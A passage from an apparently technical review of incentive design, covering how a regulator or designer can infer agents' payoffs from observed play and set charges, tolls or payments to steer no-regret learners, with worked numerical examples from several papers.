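samples per probe. With four agents, ten probes, a range of 1 and 95% confidence, an error of 0.1 takes about 485 samples per probe, and an error of 0.05 takes about 1,940. Doubling the number of probes to 20 raises the first figure only to about 555, but it more than doubles the total number of plays.

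Extra probes justify that drawback only if their limits cross. More observations also raise the noise test's cut-off, but slowly. If all comparisons are equally noisy, the cut-off rises from about 2 standard deviations of a single comparison with 2 observations to at most 3.7 with 20.

If the noise is large compared with the violations an agent could commit, repeated readings of the same choices are a better use of effort. For example, when the prices are nearly equal, as with (10,11) and (11,10), recording errors of a few per cent could hide most violations. Averaging four independent readings would halve those errors.

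For recovering payoffs from mixed play, the minimum number of probes depends on how many actions the rival has, as in the tax example.

When choices reveal only a ranking, Krishnamurthy recommends keeping every utility that fits the data, arguing that a single best-fitting one isn't useful. A single estimate makes more sense when further assumptions determine the payoffs, but sampling error still leaves a range of plausible values around it.

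In the tax example, the observer inferred that Top was worth 3 more to Row than Bottom when Column played Left. If the observer had estimated Column's two mixes from 500 plays each, each frequency would have a margin of error of about 0.04, and the advantage could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.2. A designer who wanted to stop Row from playing Top, and relied only on the estimate of 3, might set a tax of 3.2 and find it too low. Knowing the range, the designer would set the tax above 4.2.

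## Setting incentives when the form of the payoffs is partly known

A designer who assumes a formula for the payoffs with only a few unknown numbers may need a handful of observations, while a search that treats the agents as a black box can take thousands of games.

### Two observations and a charge

Suppose an agent chooses an action x and pays a charge of p per unit. It minimises

θ(x − c)²/2 + px,

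where c is the action it would choose without a charge and θ measures how costly it is to move away from c. (The work in this section mostly describes agents as minimising costs, which is equivalent to maximising utilities.) At the agent's best choice the derivative θ(x − c) + p is zero, so

x = c − p/θ.

If the agent chooses 3 when p = 0 and 2.5 when p = 1, then c = 3 and θ = 2. A designer who wants the agent to choose 1 solves 1 = 3 − p/2 and sets the charge p to 4.

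The answer depends on the formula, because the designer has seen charges of only 0 and 1. Suppose each extra unit of charge cuts the action by a sixth, so that x = 3 × (5/6)ᵖ. This rule fits both observations, but at a charge of 4 the agent chooses about 1.45. If the designer then draws a new line through the last two observations, it gives a charge of about 5.3, at which the agent chooses 1.15. A few more rounds bring the action close to 1. A wrong formula therefore does less harm if the designer keeps observing the agent's choices and correcting the charge.

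### Estimating the parameters of several agents

Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, assume that each agent's utility is linear in its unknown parameters but may depend on everyone's actions. For each observed action and each alternative, they calculate how much more the agent would have gained from the alternative. They then use a linear program to find the parameters that minimize the largest such gain. The method returns every set of parameters that fits equally well. It can also use data from agents who have not reached equilibrium, if each new action is at least roughly as good as the agent's previous one, given what the others were doing. Maddux and colleagues apply this version to advertising by Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

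One of their examples shows why the whole set matters. Two firms set prices P₁ and P₂, and firm 1 sells a + bP₁ + dP₂ + eξ units, where ξ is an economic indicator that the observer can see. The price that maximises firm 1's revenue satisfies

a + 2bP₁ + dP₂ + eξ = 0.

Multiplying all four parameters by the same number changes nothing, so the observer can learn at most three ratios. But both equilibrium prices are linear in ξ, so all the observations together give only two equations, and a line of candidates remains however long the observer watches.

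A regulator could supply the missing equation by varying a charge on firm 2, which would change P₂ for a reason unrelated to ξ. Firm 1's reaction would then reveal the third ratio. Varying a charge on firm 1 as well would fix the scale in money.

### Learning and steering at the same time

In *Adaptive Incentive Design*, Ratliff and Fiez (2018) combine estimation with control. Their planner has an objective that depends on the agents' actions and the payments. It first minimises this objective as if it could choose both, which gives a target action and a target payment for each agent. It then has to find incentives that make the target an equilibrium.

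Each agent's cost is a weighted sum of functions that the planner knows, with weights that it doesn't know. In the quadratic example, the marginal cost is w₁x + w₀, where w₁ = θ and w₀ = −θc. In equilibrium,

w₁x + w₀ + p = 0.

The planner sets p and sees x, so each equilibrium gives it a linear equation in the weights. This remains true when the cost depends on other agents' actions, because the planner sees those too.

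In each round, the planner posts an incentive and observes the equilibrium. It uses its current estimates to calculate the error, w₁x + w₀ + p, and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. It also rules out weights under which the observed action would maximise the agent's cost instead of minimising it. Finally, it chooses a new incentive that would make the target an equilibrium if the estimates were right.

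Suppose the planner wants the agent in our example to choose 1 and starts by guessing c = 3 and θ = 3. The true θ is still 2. In each round the planner lowers w₁ by 0.2 times the error times x, and w₀ by 0.2 times the error.

| Round | Estimate of θ | Charge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.13 | 4.85 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 4.43 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 4.18 | 0.91 |
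| 6 | 3.45 | 4.06 | 0.97 |

The charge approaches 4 and the action approaches 1, as the planner wanted. But the estimate of θ moves away from the true value and settles near 3.5, and the estimate of c falls to about 2.15. Once the agent is close to the target, the observations are nearly identical, so they are too close together to determine a line.

To learn the weights, the planner has to keep varying the incentives, a requirement that control engineers call persistence of excitation. Ratliff and Fiez prove that the estimates then converge exponentially fast to the true weights. But their definition of persistence of excitation is too strong, because it requires every equilibrium to be informative about all of an agent's weights. Each equilibrium gives only one equation for those weights, which isn't enough if there are two or more. The usual definition requires only that several observations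 together be informative about all the weights.

Ratliff and Fiez show that if the estimates are accurate, some equilibrium of the real game will be close to the target. The game may have other equilibria, though, so accurate estimates don't guarantee that the players will reach the target.

Both problems occur in their first simulation. Two players each choose an angle, and each wants to be near zero but far from the other. Without incentives, the game has two stable equilibria. When the planner could use incentives of any size, the target became the only stable equilibrium, but the estimate for one player didn't converge. When the planner also tried to keep the incentives small, both estimates converged, but the game again had a second stable equilibrium away from the target.

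In the second simulation, a regulator wants two competing firms to charge prices of 5 and 7. The firms adjust their prices gradually rather than jumping to equilibrium. Prices reached the targets almost at once, while the estimates took much longer to become accurate. The regulator could steer prices even when it used the wrong functions to model the firms' behaviour.

### Probing less often over time

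Constantly varying the incentives keeps sending agents away from the target, so Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, probe less often over time. They measure the planner's loss by its regret, which is the sum over rounds of the squared difference between the actual social cost and the lowest possible one. "No-regret" means that the average regret per round goes to zero.

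Each agent faces a charge per unit of its own action, plus a fixed amount set so that the total at the target equals the target payment. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that no other convex incentive based on the agent's own action achieves the target with lower payments. Any such incentive must cancel the agent's marginal cost at the target, which fixes its slope there, and must also equal the target payment there. A convex curve never falls below the straight line that has the same slope and value at that point.

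The planner models each agent's marginal cost as a polynomial in everyone's actions. Each polynomial has 10 weights with three agents and degree two, and 286 with ten agents and degree three. The agents' costs must satisfy a convexity condition that makes the equilibrium unique under any charges. Roughly, an agent's own action has to affect its marginal cost more than the other agents' actions do.

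The planner estimates the weights by least squares. It leaves out observations in which an agent is at the edge of its permitted range, because the agent's marginal cost and the charge need not cancel there.

Before each round, the planner checks how uncertain its estimates are. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, it draws the charges at random from a normal distribution and updates the estimates. Otherwise, it sets the charges that should produce the target. The threshold in round t is 1/(t^γ log t), where the planner chooses γ between 1/2 and 1. The number of rounds with random charges then grows like t^γ log t, so they make up a shrinking share of the total.

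The estimates still converge, because least squares needs only what Vasileiou and colleagues call diminishing excitation. This means that information about the least-known combination of weights has to grow faster than log t, whereas under persistent excitation it would grow in proportion to t.

With γ = 1/2, the squared error of the estimates shrinks like 1/√t, and total regret grows no faster than √t log t. Halving the error in the weights therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million cuts the bound on average regret by about 85%. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), proved the result only for γ of at least 2/3 and for agents whose costs don't depend on one another.

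These rates are less useful to a regulator than they look, because the noise in this version affects only the record of the charges, and a regulator knows what it charged. Vasileiou and colleagues have in mind a separate body, such as a statistical agency, that does the estimating. If the agents respond exactly, a regulator could find 10 weights per agent from 10 sufficiently different equilibria and would not need to probe again.

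#### Noise in the agents' responses

A regulator is more likely to face agents whose responses vary. In the second version of the framework, agents respond to p + v, where v is a random shock the planner doesn't see. Ordinary least squares then gives biased estimates, however much data the planner collects.

Suppose an agent's marginal cost is θx with θ = 2, so it chooses x = −(p + v)/2, where p is the charge (a subsidy if negative) and v is a shock. Least squares estimates θ by dividing the sum of −px over all rounds by the sum of x². Each x² includes the square of a shock, and these squares don't average out to zero. If the charges have four times the variance of the shocks, the estimate converges to 1.6 instead of 2.

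The remedy is for the planner to post the same charge more than once and replace x² with the product of two separate responses. Since their shocks are independent, the product of the shocks averages zero, and the estimate converges to 2. Vasileiou and colleagues use a third response to decide whether the agents were far enough from the edges of their ranges for the observation to count. This response has its own shock, so selecting on it doesn't distort the other two.

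With this correction, they prove the same rates as before. Regret now compares the planner with one that knows the agents' costs but faces the same shocks, so it excludes any loss the shocks would cause anyway.

They suggest that the shocks can also represent errors in the assumed formula, but repeating a charge would repeat the error, and the correction wouldn't remove it. They tested a wrong formula separately by fitting cubic polynomials to a version of the two-angle game. The charges approached the right ones but stopped a constant distance away.

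#### What the simulations measure

The main simulations have three agents with cubic costs, each choosing an action between −1 and 1, and the planner wants all three to choose 0.5. Over ten runs of each version, the errors and the average regret fell at about the predicted rates. Results in the earlier paper were also close to the predicted rates over 100 runs, but when the random charges varied too little, average regret hardly fell during the simulation.

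In the three-agent example, the social cost is half the squared distance from the target plus the squared payments. It leaves out the agents' own costs. Calculated from the published formulas, those costs total about −1.3 at the equilibrium without incentives and 3.9 at the target, where no payments are made. The planner therefore reduces the social cost to zero but leaves the agents as a group worse off.

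#### Games that unfold over a season

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions change a shared state, such as a level of pollution. The agents plan ahead within a season but not beyond it, so each season counts as one game. The planner knows its own social cost, how actions change the state and how noisy its observations are. It uses the noise level to correct the bias in least squares. It also chooses payments that nearly balance, with charges on some agents funding subsidies to others.

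The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables describing the state grows. With n variables, if the planner reduces its probing at the best rate, the bound on average regret after H seasons falls roughly like H^(−1/(2n+1)). Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many seasons with one variable and 100 billion times as many with five.

### Adjusting charges without estimating costs

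The no-regret planner estimates dozens of weights to find one charge per agent. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this estimation. A hypergradient is the slope of the social cost with respect to the charges. It combines the effect of actions on the social cost, which the planner knows, with the effect of charges on equilibrium actions, which the planner doesn't know. The paper's social-gradient method uses only the first effect. It raises each agent's charge at a rate equal to the increase in social cost per unit increase in that agent's action.

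Suppose again that the agent has c = 3 and θ = 2, and that the social cost is (x − 1)²/2, whose slope is x − 1. With no charge, the agent chooses 3, where the slope is 2, so the planner adds 2 to the charge. The agent then chooses 2 and the planner adds 1. Next, the agent chooses 1.5 and the planner adds 0.5. The charge approaches 4 without any estimate of c or θ.

The rule is less obviously effective with several agents, because each charge can affect everyone's action. Let g be the gradient of the social cost with respect to the actions, and let the matrix J describe how equilibrium actions respond to the charges. Under the rule, the social cost changes at the rate g·Jg. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that this rate is negative whenever g is not zero, so the social cost falls until it reaches its minimum.

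The proof needs a convexity condition like the one in the no-regret framework. The condition fails, for example, when two agents have marginal costs of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, so that each agent's marginal cost depends more on the other's action than on its own. If the planner then raises the first charge by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the equilibrium value of x₁ rises by 1 and that of x₂ falls by 1, the opposite of what the planner intended.

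Large steps can also overshoot. If the planner in the single-agent example added five times the slope, the action would jump from 3 to −2 and then to 5.5. The basic theorem avoids this by adjusting the charges continuously. A second theorem uses shrinking steps and lets the planner adjust the charges while the agents are still moving towards equilibrium, provided that they move faster than the charges do. The planner must know in advance a safe region that contains the right charges, and it ignores any step that would leave this region. But the region depends on the agents' private costs, so the planner needs some of the information that the method was meant to do without.

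Vasileiou and colleagues simulated five agents in a network from 100 starting points, and also the two-angle game. The charges converged to the right values, though the theorems don't give a rate of convergence. The social cost was again half the squared distance from a preset target, so the method raised an agent's charge when its action was above the target and lowered it when below. With a more general social cost, the planner has to know its slope at whatever actions the agents choose. The no-regret algorithm needs only the target actions and payments.

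### Tolls that produce a target traffic flow

A similar result holds for road traffic under weaker assumptions about payoffs. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) considers a planner who wants a particular amount of traffic on each road but doesn't know how delays depend on traffic. There are so many drivers that no single one affects the delays. In each query, the planner posts tolls and observes the resulting equilibrium flow.

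With two roads, the planner can find the right toll by repeatedly halving the range of possible tolls. Suppose road A always takes 30 minutes and road B takes 10 + 40x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Without tolls, half the drivers take each road. The planner wants a quarter to take B and knows that the right toll on B is worth between 0 and 32 minutes. A toll of 16 leaves 10% on B, which is too few. A toll of 8 leaves 30%, 12 leaves 20%, and 10 leaves 25%.

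A version of this works in any network where some tolls produce the target. Let f be the flow under the current tolls τ, let f\* be the target, and let τ\* be tolls that produce it. Drivers in equilibrium can't gain by switching routes, so at the delays and tolls they face under τ, the flow f\* would cost at least as much as f. In the same way, at the delays and tolls under τ\*, the flow f would cost at least as much as f\*. Adding these two inequalities, and using the fact that delays never fall as traffic rises, leaves

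Σ (τ\*ₑ − τₑ)(fₑ − f\*ₑ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the roads e. On balance, then, roads with too much traffic need higher tolls.

The planner knows everything in this inequality except τ\*, so each query rules out all the tolls on one side of a plane through the current ones. The ellipsoid method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the remaining candidates, tries the tolls at its centre, and uses the result to shrink it. If the delays rise at some minimum rate with traffic, tolls close to τ\* produce flows close to the target. With m roads, the method then takes at most about 2m(m + 1) ln(R/r) queries, where R is the initial uncertainty about the tolls and r is the error the planner can accept. For ten roads and R/r = 1,000, that is about 1,500 queries. Trying every combination of ten toll levels per road would take 10 billion.

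Bhaskar and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough under fairly general conditions, including when drivers have different origins and destinations. They give tighter bounds for series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, and for linear delays when all drivers share an origin and destination. They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries.

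### Choosing the target

A traffic authority that wants to minimise total travel time needs to know more about the delays than one that only wants to meet a traffic target, such as a limit on traffic past a school. Suppose that in the two-road example the delays were reversed, so that B always took 30 minutes and A took 10 + 40y, where y is A's share of drivers. Every toll would produce the same flow as before. Half the drivers would still take each road without a toll, and a toll of 10 on B would still leave 25% of them there. But while that toll minimises the average journey time in the original case, cutting it from 30 minutes to 27.5, it raises the average to 37.5 in the reversed case.

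The authority could tell the cases apart by timing some journeys. It could also observe a day with slightly more traffic, when all the extra drivers would use whichever road always takes 30 minutes.

For firms that harm one another, an assumption about payoffs can provide the missing information. Suppose two identical firms have responded to a range of charges, and the regulator has worked out that firm 1's marginal cost is 4x₁ + x₂ − 30. Without charges, both firms choose 6. Firm 1's total cost must be

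2x₁² + x₁x₂ − 30x₁ + h(x₂),

where h, like the harm between the two radio firms, has no effect on play. Vasileiou and colleagues leave such terms out of their model for this reason.

If the regulator knows that a firm with x = 0 suffers no harm from its rival, then h must be zero. An extra unit of x₂ then costs firm 1 x₁, and a charge of 5 leads both firms to choose 5, which minimizes their total cost. Zero harm at x = 0 is plausible for a radio firm that earns money only from its own transmissions, since a silent firm has no signal for its rival to drown out. But if each unit of x₂ costs firm 1 an extra 12 even when firm 1 is silent, and the same holds in reverse, both firms should choose 3, and the right charge is 15.

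## Learning payoffs by paying agents who are still learning

Most of the methods so far record what agents do only after they reach an equilibrium, but real agents may never reach one. One reason, reviewed in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), is that under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. If a computer can't find the equilibrium, firms reacting to one another presumably can't either.

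People may keep changing their behaviour even in simple games. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) analysed an experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, bid for advertising positions in one auction per second for 25 minutes. The bidders changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even when they knew their own values and faced the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, under which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy.

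### No regret instead of equilibrium

An agent's regret is what it would have earned from the best fixed action, given what everyone else did, minus what it earned. A no-regret learner's average regret falls to zero or below as it plays more rounds. In the radio game, high power always earns 1 more than low power, so a firm that uses low power in 50 rounds out of 1,000 has a total regret of 50, or 0.05 per round.

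Simple algorithms achieve this. Exponential weights, which Hartline describes, chooses an action with higher probability the more that action would have earned in the past. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n), whatever the other agents do. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.017. The algorithm has to randomise because an opponent who could predict its choice could make it the wrong one every time.

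If every agent learns this way, their average joint play over the rounds approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by committing in advance to a single action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, but so do many other patterns of play.

In repeated learning, unlike in the one-shot setting, agents don't have to be in equilibrium in any round, and their choices can depend on everything that happened before. The same rules may therefore produce different play when the designer tries them again. Agents still can't give up much payoff to influence the designer's later behaviour, because doing so adds to their regret.

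In the auction experiment, regret fell over time but not to zero. During the second half of the session, the bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the gap was not due to differences in ability. They suggest that low-value bidders bid too much because they were frustrated by repeatedly losing.

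An observer can also use regret to infer values from bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) developed this approach for online advertising auctions in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*. In the version that Nisan and Noti tested, the observer calculates the regret a bidder would have had under each possible value, then picks the value with the least regret. This method was at least as accurate as methods that assume equilibrium, though all the methods made large errors for low-value bidders.

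A designer who can pay the agents doesn't have to rely on whatever data the market happens to produce.

### The payment search

Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B, and the designer wants to know by how much. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the difference does too. The designer offers a bonus for choosing B. If the agent switches to B, the difference must be smaller than the bonus, and if it stays with A, the difference must be larger. The designer then tries a bonus in the middle of the remaining interval. If the true difference is 0.37, four tests go as follows:

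| Bonus for B | Agent's choice | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | B | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | A | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Ten tests would narrow the interval to less than 0.001.

This works if the agent always picks the better action, but a learner may not. When the bonus is 0.375, B is better than A by only 0.005. If the agent's total regret after N rounds can be as high as √N, it could choose A for 40,000 rounds without exceeding that limit.

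Learners also remember earlier tests. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can build up negative regret, which leaves it free to choose badly later. Suppose the first two tests last 1,000 rounds each and the agent picks the better action throughout. It earns 130 more than if it had always chosen A, and 120 more than if it had always chosen B. When the bonus becomes 0.375, it could choose A for 24,000 rounds before its regret rose to zero.

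### Payments that follow the agent

For a single agent, Zhang, Chen and colleagues learn payoffs without separate tests. The designer starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the agent used and raises the others, keeping the average payment at 1 and every payment between 0 and 2. The agent moves towards the actions with the highest total of payoff and payment, while the designer makes those actions less attractive. Over many rounds, the average totals become nearly equal, so the designer can infer the differences in payoff from the differences in average payment.

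In the example, suppose the designer lowers the payment for A by 0.05 and raises the payment for B by 0.05 whenever the agent chooses A, and does the reverse whenever it chooses B. An agent that always picks the better action chooses A until the bonus for B reaches 0.4. It then chooses B, which brings the bonus back to 0.3, and it alternates between the two actions from then on. The average bonus settles at 0.35, and smaller steps would bring it closer to 0.37.

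Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that this works for any no-regret learner. The agent can't build up much negative regret, because the designer keeps removing the advantage of whichever action the agent uses. If the agent has m actions and a total regret of at most C√T after T rounds, learning its payoffs to accuracy ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds.

### Holding the other agents at a chosen profile

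With several agents, the difference between A and B depends on what the others do. The designer therefore pays each of the other agents 2 for playing a chosen action. Payoffs in the game can't differ by more than 1, so the chosen action is better than any other by at least 1, whatever anyone else does. Each time an agent plays a different action, its regret grows by at least 1. If its regret after N rounds is at most √N, it can play a different action in at most 100 rounds out of 10,000.

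In the radio game, the designer would hold firm 2 at low power and measure what firm 1 gained from high power. The designer would then hold firm 2 at high power and measure again, and afterwards swap the firms' roles.

In the model of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the designer also sends each agent a private signal before every round. If the designer wants to keep an agent on a particular action, it signals the action it will pay for. The agent whose payoffs it is measuring gets a special signal instead. Agents see their signals but not the payments, and each agent must have low regret over the rounds with each signal, not just over all rounds combined. Otherwise, an agent could build up negative regret while the designer was measuring someone else, then use it to offset regret in the rounds when its own payoffs were being measured.

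### How many rounds this takes

Let M be the number of possible combinations of the agents' actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most a polynomial in M, divided by ε². They also prove two lower bounds. With n agents, the designer needs at least about nM log(1/ε)/log M rounds, because it has to learn on the order of nM payoff differences and sees only one of the M combinations each round. It also needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 when C = 1 and ε = 0.01, because in a shorter run an agent could behave as if its payoffs were slightly different without exceeding its regret limit.

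Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reduce the upper bound for the payment search to the order of n³MC²/ε², whereas the proof by Zhang, Chen and colleagues has a term with M³. They test two bonuses, a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the interval, instead of one in the middle. At least one of these is a quarter of the interval or more from the true difference, so the agent has a clear reason to choose correctly in that test. A test is decisive if the agent chooses B in at least three-quarters of the rounds or at most one-quarter. Each test has its own signal, or context, and the agents learn separately in each context.

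In an example where the true difference is 0.37, the first bonuses are 0.25 and 0.75. With a single agent and C = 1, each test lasts 256 rounds. At 0.75, the agent must choose B in at least three-quarters of the rounds. After allowing for the agent's mistakes, the designer concludes that the difference is at most 0.83. The test at 0.25 may be indecisive because 0.25 is too close to the true difference. In the worst case, a pair of tests therefore removes only a sixth of the interval. The designer would need roughly 400,000 rounds to guarantee an interval as narrow as the one in the table.

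Yorulmaz and Başar describe their rate as matching the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, which is true only of its dependence on ε. Their upper bound multiplies M by 1/ε², while the lower bound is the larger of a term with M and a term with 1/ε², so a large gap remains for games with many actions.

The method is also impractical for such games. The simulated spectrum market, with four firms and 25 power levels each, has 390,625 combinations of actions and would need about 1.6 million searches. With C = 1, the first pair of tests in each search would take about 100,000 rounds. At one round per second, these first pairs alone would take about 5,000 years. The method is better suited to agents with a handful of actions each.

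### Games with several stages

When agents move in turn, the designer may see only the moves they actually make. If a buyer accepts the first offer, for instance, nobody finds out how the seller would have answered a counter-offer. Yorulmaz and Başar deal with this by choosing a complete plan for every agent and measuring one decision at a time. At each decision, the search compares the agent's expected payoffs from the available actions, assuming play has reached that decision and everyone follows the plan afterwards.

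The designer pays each of the other agents for following its plan along the path of play. It pays the agent it is measuring for following the plan at its other decisions, plus the test bonus. If another agent departs from the plan, the measured agent gets an even larger payment, as long as it followed the plan at those other decisions. Without this larger payment, the measured agent might avoid a decision because of what the others would do afterwards, and the designer would never see why.

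Decisions that rarely arise take more rounds to measure. If play reaches a decision with probability ρ, the upper bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ρ². The upper bound for a decision that arises in 1% of rounds is therefore 10,000 times as large as for one that always arises. The lower bound grows only like 1/ρ.

The number of searches also grows quickly, because the designer repeats the searches for every combination of complete plans. In Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck, each player has six possible decisions with two options each. That gives 64 plans per player, 4,096 combinations and up to 98,304 searches.

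### Steering towards an equilibrium

Payments can also move learners from one equilibrium to another. In the version of the Stag Hunt that Yorulmaz and Başar use, two hunters each choose stag or hare. The row shows a hunter's own choice, the column shows the other's, and the entry is the hunter's own payoff:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

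In a stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare, but both are worse off hunting hare. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how a designer who knows the payoffs can steer learners to the better equilibrium. The designer pays each hunter who hunts stag a small bonus α, plus 1 if the other hunts hare. Hunting stag is then better whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunt stag, the designer pays each of them only α.

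A smaller bonus costs less, but it gives the agents less reason to obey. Agents with a total regret of √T can disobey in up to √T/α rounds. Over a million rounds with α = 0.03, that is about 33,000 rounds, or 3%. Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance payments against disobedience by shrinking α in proportion to T^(−1/4), so the average payment per round goes to zero. The total payment still has to grow, because with a fixed total budget some learners can stay at the worse equilibrium in all but a finite number of rounds.

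These vanishing payments wouldn't solve the problem of the two radio firms. Low power for both is not an equilibrium of their game, so a regulator would have to keep paying each firm at least 1 per round for using low power.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues allow for such lasting payments and also drop the assumption that the designer knows the payoffs. Their designer tries to maximize its own objective minus its payments. It first learns the payoffs, then calculates the best combination of recommendations and payments that would make the agents willing to comply. Because its estimates aren't exact, it pays a little extra to make sure they do. The designer's average result comes within about T^(−1/4) of this optimum. With some no-regret learners, even a designer who knew the whole game couldn't do better in the long run.

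### Learning, computing and steering together

Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open whether a designer could find and reach its best equilibrium in a multi-stage game while seeing only the realised outcomes. Yorulmaz and Başar show that it can, if the agents learn separately in each context. They target an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the designer draws a complete plan for everyone and privately recommends an action to each agent whenever that agent has to decide. No agent can gain by disobeying these recommendations.

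Their Learn-Compute-Steer algorithm mixes three tasks:

- **Learning.** In T rounds, the designer uses about T^(3/4) for payment searches, or about 32,000 rounds in a million. Each time it completes a full set of estimates, it starts again with twice the accuracy.
- **Computing.** In every round, it shifts its recommendations towards outcomes it prefers, with a penalty for the largest gain that an agent could get by disobeying. It calculates this gain from its latest estimates.
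- **Steering.** In the remaining rounds, it makes the recommendations and pays each agent a bonus of T^(−1/8) if everyone obeys. If only some do, it pays each obedient agent 8nT^(1/8).

Over T rounds, the designer's average shortfall from its best equilibrium shrinks like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The gap between what the agents do and what they would do if they followed the plans and recommendations shrinks at the same rate. The average payment shrinks more slowly, like T^(−1/8), so cutting its bound to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

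In a run of a million rounds with two agents, the bonus for obedience is about 0.18. The payment for obeying when the other agent doesn't is about 90, although neither agent can earn more than 1 from the game itself. Some growth in this payment is unavoidable, because Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on payments per round works for every multi-stage game when the designer sees only outcomes. Some situations arise so rarely that only a very large payment there would change an agent's plans.

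### The Stag Hunt and Kuhn poker simulations

Yorulmaz and Başar ran their algorithm 20 times on the Stag Hunt. The simulated hunters began following recommendations after the first few updates. The recommendations shifted more gradually towards both hunters choosing stag. In ten runs of Kuhn poker, after some initial movement, the shortfall, the disobedience and the average payments all fell over 50,000 steering rounds.

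The Stag Hunt is a weak test of learning. The designer's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium, so the designer would have shifted to recommending stag even if it had learned nothing about the hunters' payoffs.

It is also unclear how much the designer could have learned in either game. With the test lengths from the multi-stage theorem, a single test in a two-player game takes more than a million rounds, but a run with 50,000 steering rounds would include only about 3,500 learning rounds. Either the simulations used much shorter tests, or the plotted results come from before the designer had completed one. The plots also leave out the learning rounds, so they don't show the payments the designer made while learning.

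### Do agents start afresh in each context?

The payment search can give the wrong answer if agents don't learn separately in each context. Suppose a firm's software ignores the contexts and picks whichever action would have earned more over all rounds so far. The true difference is again 0.37, and the designer tests a bonus of 0.75 for 256 rounds, then 0.25 for another 256. By the end of the first test, B is ahead by about 97. During the second, its lead shrinks by only 0.12 per round, so the software would take about 810 rounds to switch to A. The designer sees it choose B throughout and concludes that the difference is at most 0.33.

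A firm has good reason to pool its data this way, because its underlying payoffs are the same in every context. Software could keep separate records if its owner agreed to set it up that way, but people would struggle to forget what they had just learned.

The algorithm of Zhang, Chen and colleagues needs no signals for a single agent. With several agents, it reuses the same few signals, so a firm with 25 power levels needs 26 signals. Yorulmaz and Başar's method uses a new context for every agent in every test. In the four-firm market, the first pair of tests in each search would require over 12 million contexts. Their better bound therefore relies more heavily on the assumption of separate learning, and they list relaxing it as an open problem.

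Regret that never disappears, like that of the low-value bidders in the auction experiment, also limits what a designer can learn by paying agents. An agent that acts on payoffs up to 0.1 away from its true ones can have an average regret of no more than 0.1. If the designer can't rule out that much regret, it can't tell those payoffs from the true ones, however many rounds it observes.

### The cost of learning

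While the designer measures one agent, it pays each of the others 2 per round, twice the most each could earn from the game. With four agents, these payments total 6 per round, plus anything it pays the agent it is measuring, but the four agents' payoffs from the game total at most 4.

A cleverer method could lower these amounts, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of learning rounds. In their example, when one agent plays its favourite action, all the others get a payoff of zero, whatever they do. To learn anything about the others' payoffs, the designer has to pay this agent at least 1 in every round to choose a different action.

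### What the designer can aim for

Even after these payments, the designer learns each agent's payoffs only up to a term that depends only on the other agents' actions, because such a term never affects the agent's own choices. This is enough for the designer to steer agents towards its own objective, such as low total power in a frequency band. The designer already knows how much it values each outcome, and whether agents will follow its recommendations depends only on the payoff differences it has measured.

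Knowing the differences between an agent's payoffs isn't enough to find the outcome with the highest total payoff for the agents. In the Stag Hunt simulation, Yorulmaz and Başar give the designer the average of the hunters' payoffs as its objective. The designer could not have worked out that average from its payment searches, which would show only that stag is better by 0.3 when the other hunter hunts stag, and hare is better by 0.6 when the other hunts hare. As with the two radio firms, other payoffs with the same differences could make a different outcome best for the group.

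## When agents anticipate the designer or change equilibrium

Most of the methods so far need agents who respond to the current rules without considering how their choices will affect later rules. They also need the same rules to produce the same play every time. If either condition fails, more data of the same kind makes the designer's estimates more precise but doesn't correct their bias.

### An agent that hides what it wants

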